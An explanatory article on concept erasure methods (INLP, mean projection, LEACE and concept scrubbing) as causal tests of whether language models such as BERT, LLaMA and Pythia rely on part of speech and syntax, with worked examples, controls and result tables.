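# Concept erasure experiments as causal tests of what language models rely on

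## What does erasing a concept test that probing does not?

Concept erasure tests whether a language model uses a concept, while probing, an older method, tests only whether the concept is present in the model's internal states. A concept here is any property of a text that one can label, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Researchers edit the internal states until a simple classifier can no longer predict the concept from them, then measure how the model's behavior changes. If the model gets worse at its task by more than comparable edits would explain, that is evidence that it was using the concept.

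### Hidden states and probes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Most current models learn by next-word prediction. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow, and training raises the probability of the words that do follow in real text. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which is used in much of the work on erasure, learns by masked-word prediction instead, filling in a hidden word from the words on both sides. A model does better at either task if it has some command of grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer to it.

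The model computes its prediction from the text in layers. It first turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the standard version of BERT). Each layer then takes the vectors for all the tokens and produces a new vector for each, mixing in information from the others. A final step turns the last layer's vectors into word probabilities. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, which many papers call an activation or a representation. Later layers get information from earlier ones through these vectors, so the vectors are a natural place to look for what the model has extracted from the text.

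Nobody assigns any of the 768 numbers in the hidden state to represent "plural", so researchers have to search for that information. They run the model on labeled text, store the hidden states, and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state. This doesn't change the model. The most common probe is a linear one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and uses the sum to predict the label.

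Probes are often very accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't show that a model uses the concept being probed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to sort words into 45 parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. The probe was right 97.2% of the time.

### Present is not the same as used

One reason for caution about probing is that the probe may have learned the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed only by memorizing which word goes with which tag. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 92.8% on them and 97.3% on real parts of speech, so its success on the real task is little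 evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it ranks ELMo's layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). In work on erasure, selectivity instead means how far an edit leaves other concepts untouched.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are not much like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, and the ideal solver only memorizes. This dispute is about how to measure whether information is present in the model. Even a flawless probe and control would not show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

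Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, addressed that question by building tasks for which a concept was useless. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one model on about 70,000 pairs from a standard dataset, keeping only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They trained another model on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. In one architecture, the probe's accuracy was 82.79% on the first model and 82.93% on the second, where guessing would give 50%.

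Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and still nearly equal. In a simpler test, the inputs were strings of letters, and the right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

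These were small models that predate the transformer, the architecture behind BERT and nearly all later language models, and a model that predicts words probably does need tense. The experiment is therefore not evidence that language models ignore what probes find in them. But one clear case is enough to show that a model can contain information without using it, and larger studies have since found that this happens in transformers too. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained syntax probes on 32 open models and tested whether the probes' accuracy predicted how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical counterpart. They found no significant relation across the whole benchmark. On difficult sentence pairs, a probe's success in recovering the relevant link, such as the one from subject to verb, matched the model's success in choosing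 the grammatical sentence only 40 to 60 percent of the time.

Comparing scores this way is indirect, since a model may use syntax and still fail a test for other reasons. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) locates the gap somewhat more precisely, using sentences like "Anna promised Tom to leave", where the reader must work out that Anna will leave. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe recovered the right person every time, while the model's own answers scored 0.792. Reading the hidden states through the model's own output step, without a trained probe, also gave 0.792. The hidden states contained the information, but the output step did not fully use it.

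Under Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about that property and the system uses the information for its task. Harding adds that the pattern should in principle be able to misrepresent the property. Probing provides evidence about whether the information is present, but testing whether the system uses it requires another method.

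### The logic of erasure

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's hidden states. If the model uses a property Z for a task T, removing Z should make it worse at T. If removing Z makes little or no difference, Z was probably not contributing much. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model predictions, accordingly defines a concept's effect as the difference between f(h) and f(h′), where h is the original hidden state, h′ is the same hidden state after erasure, and f is the rest of the model.

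Almost any damage to a hidden state can hurt performance, so a drop after erasing Z does not by itself show that the model was using Z. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions and compared the harm. Only harm beyond that of this random-direction control counts as evidence that the model was using Z. Because the edit might have destroyed other information along with Z, they also ran a gold-label control, in which they gave the true labels back and checked whether performance recovered. The method builds on probing, since a concept can be erased only if a probe can find it first, but the two can give very different results. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe predicted a property and how much removing that property hurt word prediction.

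Suppose, as a toy example, that two models have the same hidden states, each made up of just two numbers. The hidden state is (+1, 2) after a plural subject and (−1, 2) after a singular one. Model A uses the first number, predicting "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. Model B uses only the second number, which might indicate that a verb comes next. A probe trained on these hidden states learns that a positive first number means plural, and it scores 100% on both models because their hidden states are identical. Erasing the plural/singular distinction sets the first number to 0, so both kinds of subject yield (0, 2).

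| Hidden state | Probe's answer | Number read by model A | Number read by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, (+1, 2) | plural | +1, so "are" | 2 |
| Singular, (−1, 2) | singular | −1, so "is" | 2 |
| Either, after erasure, (0, 2) | a guess | 0, no preference | 2 |

After the erasure, model A can no longer choose between "is" and "are", while model B gives exactly the same output as before. Setting the second number to 0 instead serves as a control. This leaves model A's choices intact, so its failure in the first test came from losing grammatical number, not from losing just any part of the hidden state. Further probing could not have distinguished the two models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Position* that a linear probe cannot distinguish two models that admit the same dividing line between classes, whether or not either model uses the concept.

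Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found something close to model B in small transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate from the hidden states how deeply nested the current position was (the correlation with the true depth was about 0.67), but on the harder versions of the task, removing the directions that the probe had found did not reduce the models' accuracy. The models needed a single link of attention, the mechanism by which one token's vector draws on another's. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link. However, further interventions suggested that the information about nesting helps to compute where the attention goes, so the models may use it by a route that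 the erasure did not cut.

A probe can also pick up a mixture of information the model uses and information it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down the direction of a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many features. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent.

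### What kind of causal claim is this?

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's scheme to sort claims about the insides of models into associations, interventions and counterfactuals. An association is a pattern in observations; for example, hidden states with a positive first coordinate tend to occur with plural subjects. Probe accuracy is evidence of this kind. An intervention changes something and records the result, such as how much erasing grammatical number lowers the model's accuracy on verbs over a thousand sentences. A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as whether a model that answered "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" would still have done so if its hidden state had carried no information about number.

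Running the same sentence through the model again with the edit in place shows only the effect of that edit. It doesn't show whether the edited vector is what the model would have computed with grammatical number absent and everything else the same. Joshi and colleagues argue that answering this counterfactual question requires an explicit account of which internal factors stay fixed. Erasure experiments mostly report averages over many inputs, so their evidence is interventional rather than counterfactual. Stronger claims are common. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

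An intervention can show that a representation is necessary for a behavior, meaning the behavior fails without it, or sufficient, meaning that supplying it produces the behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to explain why neither implies the other. Suppose an output requires two components, P and Q. Breaking either one breaks the output, so each is necessary, but if both are broken, repairing P alone does not restore the output, so P is not sufficient. If either component is enough on its own, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. An experimenter who breaks only P then sees no change, even though P was contributing to the output.

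Erasure tests necessity, so it can miss a concept that the model stores twice. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested sufficiency in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* by reversing the edit. Their method, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that the probes select. Activation patching, which copies hidden states from a run on one input into a run on another, can test either necessity or sufficiency.

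### Erasure and other ways of removing information

The simplest alternative is to delete neurons by setting some of the numbers in a hidden state to zero. In the toy case this was equivalent to erasure, because one position encoded grammatical number and nothing else. Real models rarely separate concepts this way. Suppose that plural is (3, 1), singular is (1, 3), and the sum, 4 in both cases, encodes that a verb comes next. Deleting the first position leaves 1 for plural and 3 for singular, so a probe can still tell them apart, and the sum is no longer 4. Deleting both positions removes all the information. Erasure removes only the direction in which the two vectors differ, turning both into (2, 2), so grammatical number is gone but the sum is still 4. Elazar and colleagues also object that with hundreds of neurons, there are soon too many combinations to test.

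Another option is to retrain the model until a probe fails on its hidden states. Retraining produces a different model, which may have learned to do the task in a new way, so its behavior is weak evidence about the original. Elazar and colleagues rejected this approach for that reason and because Elazar and Goldberg had earlier found that such training leaves some of the information behind. Erasure keeps the model's weights fixed and edits only the hidden states as the model runs.

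Experimenters can also edit the text instead of the hidden states, for example by changing "keys" to "key" and checking how the verb changes. The hidden states are then ones the model produces for a real sentence. But a text edit replaces one value with another, while erasure tries to remove grammatical number entirely, and there is hardly a way to write a sentence without it. Rewriting text is also laborious, and the templates that make it easier produce sentences much less varied than natural ones. The advantage of editing text is that the experimenter can see exactly which words have changed. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) warns that with an edit to a hidden state, it is hard and perhaps impossible to tell whether anything besides the intended property has changed.

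## How is an erasure experiment run?

An erasure experiment requires a model, labeled text and a task for measuring the model's behavior. Researchers first train a probe to confirm that the concept is present in the hidden states. They then fit an eraser, a function that edits each hidden state to remove the concept, and train new probes to check that the eraser worked. Finally, they run the rest of the model on the edited states and compare its predictions with the original ones. Elazar and colleagues established this procedure with BERT. Later work follows the same basic steps but uses different erasers and adds checks.

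### Labeling the concept

In practice the labels define the concept, because an eraser removes whatever linearly separates the labeled groups. Elazar and colleagues took their labels from annotated corpora and trained the eraser on 100,000 random tokens. Their six concepts ranged from phrase boundaries, which have two labels, to fine-grained part of speech, which has 45.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, wanted text similar to their models' training data. That text had no annotations, so they labeled it with tagging software, using about four million tokens to fit their erasers and about four million more to evaluate the result. Tagging software makes large labeled samples easy to produce, but the eraser inherits the software's mistakes.

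A third option is to generate the text. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, generated sentences from a formal grammar, so each came with its exact syntax tree. This let them label narrow concepts, such as a prepositional phrase modifying an indirect object ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat"). The drawback is that the text is artificial, with a vocabulary of fewer than 800 words.

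The first probe then has to be more accurate than always guessing the most common label. In the data that Elazar and colleagues used for named entities (people, places and so on), 86% of tokens had the same label, so a probe could reach 86% accuracy without learning anything.

### Three erasers

The basic operation is projection. To remove a direction w, written as a vector of length 1, from a hidden state h, one computes

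h′ = h − (h · w)w.

The product h · w measures how far the hidden state h extends along the direction w, and subtracting that much of w from h leaves h with no component along w. A probe that relied only on w then gives every hidden state the same score. Erasure methods differ mainly in how they choose which directions to remove.

**INLP**, or iterative nullspace projection, uses probes to find the directions to erase. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe, which for a concept with k labels is a matrix A with one row of weights per label. They then project the hidden states onto the nullspace of A, the set of vectors x for which Ax = 0. If P is the projection, then APh = 0 for every hidden state h, so this probe gives the same output for every projected state.

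One round of projection is rarely enough. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the hidden state contains the label y twice, as (y, y). If the probe uses the first number, projection leaves (0, y), and a new probe can use the second. INLP therefore repeatedly trains a new probe on the projected states and projects again. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe came within one percentage point of the majority baseline on held-out data. The eraser is the product of all the projections.

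**Mean projection** needs no probes. With two classes, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, average the hidden states in each class and project out the difference between the two averages. For more classes, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, use one direction per class:

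w_i = u_i − u_r,

where u_i is the mean of class i and u_r is the mean of all the remaining classes. For part of speech, one such direction runs from the average non-noun to the average noun. A few extreme hidden states can pull a mean away from the bulk of its class, so the method is sensitive to outliers.

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state. A linear probe's average scores over the examples in a class equal its scores at the class mean. If the means are equal, the average scores are therefore the same for every class, and letting the scores vary with the hidden state can only add error. The theorem holds when error is measured by a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that many probes minimize.

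**LEACE**, short for least-squares concept erasure, also equalizes the means, but with the smallest possible average squared change to the hidden states. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ),

where μ is the mean of all the hidden states. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts μ and then multiplies by W, which "whitens" the states, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated. Q keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from h removes that part.

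Whitening matters when the concept shares a direction with something else. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is t, which is +1 for past tense and −1 for present, and the second is t + n, where n is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Tense and grammatical number vary independently. The class means for plural and singular differ only in the second coordinate, so mean projection sets that coordinate to 0, leaving (t, 0). LEACE uses the correlation between the two coordinates to subtract only n, leaving (t, t). Both edits erase grammatical number, but the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

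### Why the number of directions matters

BERT has at most 768 independent directions to remove, and INLP removes up to one per label in every round. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions to erase information about 41 dependency labels, which give each word's grammatical relation to another word. After an edit that large, a fall in performance is weak evidence that the model relied on dependency labels in particular.

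Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared the erasers' effects on BERT's hidden states. They measured the fall in rank, which is the number of independent dimensions in which the states vary (760 before any edit), and the cosine similarity between the original and edited states, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. These are the results for dependency labels when BERT had to predict hidden words:

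| Eraser | Directions removed | Fall in rank | Similarity after erasure | Similarity after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 738 | 425 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 33 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| LEACE | 41 | 32 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

INLP's 738 directions reduced the rank by only 425, so many of them were redundant. INLP still removed more than half of the available dimensions, about 13 times as many as the other methods needed to remove. Mean projection and LEACE are therefore better suited to this kind of experiment, although INLP is still widely used.

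### Checking the removal

The original probe's failure after erasure is weak evidence that the concept is gone, because the eraser may have targeted the exact direction that probe used. Testing whether the concept is gone requires training a new probe from scratch on the edited states. When Jiang removed a single probe direction from several small models, new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case tested.

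This check should also use new data. An example in the PyPI documentation for *concept erasure*, a library that implements LEACE, trains a fresh classifier on the same data used to fit the eraser. The classifier learns nothing, as the theorem predicts, but the class means may not match exactly on other data. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, used separate data to fit the eraser, train the fresh probe and test it. After LEACE, the probe still scored 0.663, where guessing would give 0.5. They fitted each eraser on only 120 examples, far fewer than a hidden state has dimensions, so a poor estimate of the means probably explains much of the gap.

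Information can remain in a nonlinear form even after a linear check finds none. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors until a linear classifier could predict it no better than chance, but a small neural network could still recover it with 85% accuracy.

### Running the edited model

The last layer is the simplest place to intervene because the edited hidden state goes straight to the output step, so no later layer can reconstruct the concept. Elazar and colleagues did this in their main experiments. To study an earlier layer, they stopped the model there, replaced its hidden states with edited ones, and ran the remaining layers. They left BERT's special tokens, such as the marker at the start of each input, unedited because they had not used them to fit the eraser, so later layers could still use any information about the concept in those tokens.

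The probe and the edit must apply to the same vector. Jiang points out that in one family of models, the last vector in the software's stored list of hidden states is taken after a final normalization step, while an edit to the last layer acts before that step. The software doesn't warn researchers who probe one vector and edit the other.

With BERT, the results also depend on whether the word the model has to predict is masked. If the word is visible, the model mostly has to reproduce it. Elazar and colleagues ran both versions and found that the same concept could matter at different layers in each.

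There are three common measures of the change in behavior:

- **Accuracy** is the share of words for which the model's top prediction is correct.
- **Loss** is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. It rises when the model becomes less confident in the right answer, even if that answer is still its first choice.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** compares the model's full set of predictions before and after the edit. If p(v) is the original probability of word v and q(v) is its probability after the edit, then D_KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over the vocabulary. It is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions move apart.

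Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1 after "The keys to the cabinet", and erasing grammatical number changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. Accuracy does not change, because "are" is still the top prediction. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 (using natural logarithms), and the KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. KL divergence does not depend on which word is correct, so it measures how much the predictions changed but not whether they got worse.

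To judge the size of an effect, Belrose and colleagues compared the model's loss after erasure with that of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how often each token occurs. A model whose loss rises to that level no longer benefits from context.

### The random-direction control

The random-direction control accounts for the damage that removing any directions would do, but removing the same number of directions does not always make the comparison fair. Random directions are almost never redundant, so removing 738 of them leaves only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, whereas removing INLP's 738 lowered the rank by 425. The control was therefore the more destructive edit, which is why the similarity in the table is 0.19 for random directions and 0.50 for INLP. For fine-grained part of speech, INLP produced 900 directions, and removing 900 random ones wipes out the hidden state. In both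 cases, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that the control hurt word prediction more than INLP did. That result cannot show that the model ignores these concepts, because almost any edit would do less damage than such a control. A fairer control would remove enough random directions to lower the rank by the same amount as INLP.

Mean projection and LEACE have the opposite problem. Erasing a few random directions barely changes the hidden states, because most directions in a large space carry little of their variation. The directions that separate classes can carry a lot, so the targeted edit might do more harm simply because it is larger. Jiang addressed this with energy-matched controls, choosing random directions whose variance was within 20% of that of the probe's direction. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) also used energy-matched random erasure, in BERT. *A Mechanistic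 Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) instead shuffled the labels and fit the same eraser to them. This control goes through the same fitting procedure, but the shuffled labels don't mark a real concept.

None of these controls can show that the damage came from losing the concept itself. As Elazar and colleagues note, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its syntactic function, so an eraser fitted to syntactic labels may also remove information about position. Removing random directions would erase little of that information, so the targeted edit would do more harm than the random one even if the model used only position.

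### The gold-label control

The gold-label control tests whether the eraser removed more than the concept by giving the concept back to the model. Elazar and colleagues assigned a 32-number vector to each label and attached the correct one to every edited hidden state. They then trained these vectors and an enlarged output layer until performance stopped improving, keeping the rest of BERT fixed. If performance stays low even with the labels, the eraser must have removed something else that the model needed.

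Recovery is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the eraser may still have removed unrelated information, and that the labels may help the model compensate for the loss. The additional training may also teach the output layer a new way of doing the task. When the word is masked, its true part of speech is also a hint that the original model never had. With coarse part-of-speech labels restored, BERT predicted masked words better than it had before the erasure (66% against 57%), so returning to the original score is too weak a test. A stricter test compares the erased model with an unerased one that receives the same labels and training. Elazar and colleagues tried this with visible words and found that the labels and training alone added three to four points.

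### Erasing at every layer

After an edit at one early or middle layer, later layers can rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces or from tokens that the edit did not touch. Elazar and colleagues found that this often happened in BERT. In the astronomy model, a linear probe applied one attention step after the edit could recover the erased quantity almost as well as it could before the edit. If behavior stays the same after an edit, the model may have rebuilt the concept and then used it.

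Belrose and colleagues designed concept scrubbing to prevent this. It applies LEACE at every layer, in the following order:

1. Run the labeled text through the model as far as the first layer to be edited, and collect the hidden states.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to these states and their labels, and save it.
3. Apply the eraser to the states.
4. Pass the erased states through the layer to obtain the next layer's hidden states.
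5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer.

During the test, the model runs on new text with all the saved erasers in place.

Each eraser is fitted to hidden states that have already passed through the earlier erasers. Fitting all the erasers at once, to states from every layer of the unedited model, would be quicker, but they could miss their target. Suppose that in the unedited model, plural and singular differ at layer 2 only in the first coordinate of the hidden state. An eraser fitted to those states removes that difference. But once layer 1 has been scrubbed, layer 2 may reconstruct grammatical number from what remains and store it in the second coordinate, so the eraser would remove the wrong direction. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which scrubs speech-recognition models, gives the same reason for working from the first layer to the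 last.

Erasing a concept at every layer is practical only with an eraser that does little damage, because the damage accumulates from layer to layer. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE lowers the rank of BERT's hidden states by 17, while 20 rounds of INLP lower it by 360. According to Belrose and colleagues, using INLP at several layers makes a model output gibberish. The random control must also act at every layer, and Belrose and colleagues drew new random directions for each batch of text.

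Erasing part of speech at a single layer, such as layer 6, tests whether the rest of the model depends on the linear information available there. Repeating the test at other layers can suggest where that information matters most. Scrubbing tests whether the model can do its task with no linear information about part of speech at any layer, so it is a stronger test of overall reliance but cannot identify the layer responsible.

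### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge an erasure experiment:

- where the labels came from, how many there are, and how common the most frequent one is
- which vector the researchers edited, at which layers and for which tokens
- the eraser, the number of directions it removed and the resulting fall in rank
- the accuracy of fresh probes on held-out data after erasure, beside the majority baseline and the original accuracy
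- accuracy and loss or KL divergence on the model's task, before and after erasure
- the same measures for random or shuffled-label controls, and whether these match the eraser in rank and variance
- the result of restoring the gold labels, beside that of an unerased model given the same labels and training
- how much the results vary when the researchers repeat the fitting with new random seeds

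## Does word prediction depend on part of speech and syntax?

Word prediction depends on part of speech and syntax, at least in BERT, but much less than the first erasure experiments suggested. Erasing part of speech or syntactic relations makes BERT worse at predicting words, usually more so than removing random directions. The size of the drop depends on the erasure method. When researchers erased dependency labels from BERT's last layer, its accuracy fell by 87 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret.

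### The original experiments on BERT

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six concepts from BERT's last layer. In the main version of the experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

| Concept | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
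| Dependency labels | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase starts | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase ends | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The evidence that BERT relies on part of speech to predict words is stronger than the evidence that it relies on dependency labels. Erasing dependency labels caused the largest loss of accuracy, leaving BERT able to predict almost nothing, but removing 738 random directions came within five points of the same result. Erasing the 45 fine part-of-speech tags, which distinguish, for example, singular nouns from plural ones, lowered accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions did. For the 12 coarse tags, the difference was 28 points.

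When Elazar and colleagues left the word unmasked, erasing phrase boundaries slightly raised accuracy, although a probe could identify phrase starts 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common label. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer need them in the last one. When they masked the word, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%. These losses are only about half a point and one point larger, respectively, than those from random removal, but they suggest that phrase boundaries are of some use when BERT predicts a masked word from its context.

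The lack of correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from erasure (p = 0.871) is based on only these six concepts, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Ranking the concepts by harm gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. INLP removes more directions for concepts with more labels, so the ranking by harm may reflect the size of the edits as much as the importance of the concepts. Elazar and colleagues warn against using these results to rank concepts. The phrase-boundary results are better evidence that a model can encode a concept without using it at a given point, because a probe found the boundaries easily and the edit that erased them was small.

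### Function words lose the most

Erasing part of speech reduces BERT's accuracy much more on function words than on nouns and verbs. Elazar and colleagues masked each word, erased coarse part of speech and scored BERT separately on each word class. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions, from 96.40% to 18.74% on particles (such as "to" in "to go"), and from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners (such as "the"). It fell only from 46.72% to 34.99% on verbs and from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. BERT had more accuracy to lose on function words, but it also lost a larger proportion, about 80% of its correct answers on determiners compared with 20% on nouns.

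The size of each class probably explains much of this. Knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves only a handful of candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. BERT's mistakes fit this explanation. After the erasure, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences with "rotate", "say" and "final". Elazar and colleagues ran a part-of-speech tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The tagger classed 200 as nouns or verbs before the erasure and 3,982 after.

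In a further test, they removed one distinction at a time, such as the one between determiners and all other words. Removing the determiner distinction lowered overall accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%. Removing the noun distinction lowered it only to 55.79%, just below the 56.05% to 56.49% left after random removal.

These results may have a less interesting explanation. When a class has only a few members, information about the class is hard to separate from information about the words themselves. In the last layer, the direction that distinguishes determiners from other words may be close to the direction that makes BERT predict "the" or "a". Erasing the determiner direction could then prevent BERT from predicting those words, whether or not it first identifies the missing word as a determiner.

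### Smaller edits have smaller effects

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so they tested only the other three concepts. This table gives BERT's accuracy on visible words after each edit. The figures in parentheses give its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead. Unedited BERT scores 94.12%.

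| Eraser | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three concepts, because the controls removed so many directions. For fine part of speech, INLP removed 765 directions here but only 585 in the original study, where the concept had passed the control easily. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to chance factors such as the probes' starting weights. Chance variation in training can therefore change whether a concept appears to matter under INLP.

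Mean projection and LEACE give smaller effects, but for all three concepts the loss still clearly exceeds that from random removal. Erasing fine part of speech now causes the largest loss, 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE, compared with 15 and 7 for dependency labels. This comparison is fairer than the original one because the edits remove similar numbers of directions, 45 for fine part of speech and 41 for dependency labels. It may still favor fine part of speech, because some of the 45 tags cover a single word or punctuation mark, such as "to" or the comma, and erasing such a tag comes close to erasing the word or mark itself.

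Erasure also lowered accuracy when the words were masked. Erasing fine part of speech reduced accuracy from 56.98% to 34.20% with mean projection and to 37.60% with LEACE. Erasing dependency labels reduced it to 44.61% and 48.20%, respectively, and erasing coarse part of speech reduced it to 48.56% and 50.44%. With the matching random edits, accuracy never fell below 56.54%. As a proportion of starting accuracy, each loss from erasure was larger than the corresponding loss for visible words.

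The gold-label control also favors the smaller edits, mean projection and LEACE. With the true labels restored, accuracy on visible words rose to about 97% for every concept after either edit. After INLP, it rose to only 87% for dependency labels, which suggests that INLP had removed other information BERT needed.

The original study's main conclusion therefore still holds: BERT's last layer carries linear information about part of speech and dependency relations that helps it predict words. But the near-total collapse in word prediction does not show how much BERT relies on this information, since it came mostly from the size of INLP's edits. The apparent finding that dependency labels matter more than part of speech also does not hold up. The evidence on phrase boundaries still comes only from the original experiment.

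The pattern for function words partly holds up. Accuracy on determiners fell by 68 to 79 points with all three erasers, while accuracy on nouns fell by 16 points with INLP and 5 with mean projection, and rose by 1 with LEACE. But particles, which had the largest loss in the original study, lost no accuracy with mean projection or LEACE. The samples seem to have been small (every score for conjunctions is a multiple of 20%), and the published figures come from a single run, so only the result for determiners looks reliable.

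### Which layer matters?

The choice of eraser also affects where part of speech seems to matter. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time, again with the words visible, and let the remaining layers run. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. INLP's edit was much larger, so its peak at layer 6 may show where BERT is most sensitive to damage rather than where it uses part of speech.

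The control may matter as much as the eraser, however. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP, and for visible words they too found the largest effect at layer 11, a loss of 41 points relative to a random edit of the same size. Belrose and colleagues' random control removed only 18 directions, far too few to show what an edit of INLP's size does by itself. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12, so there is no single layer at which BERT uses part of speech.

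### Scrubbing part of speech from larger models

BERT is small by current standards, but Belrose and colleagues also tested next-word prediction in Meta's LLaMA models and in Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of study. They erased part of speech with concept scrubbing.

They measured the loss in bits per byte, using base-2 logarithms and dividing by the length of the text in bytes (one byte per character in plain English). A lower loss means better prediction. They also scrubbed the models with SAL for comparison, an older eraser that makes larger edits because it does not adjust for correlations between features. The last column gives the loss of a baseline predictor that uses only token frequencies.

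| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
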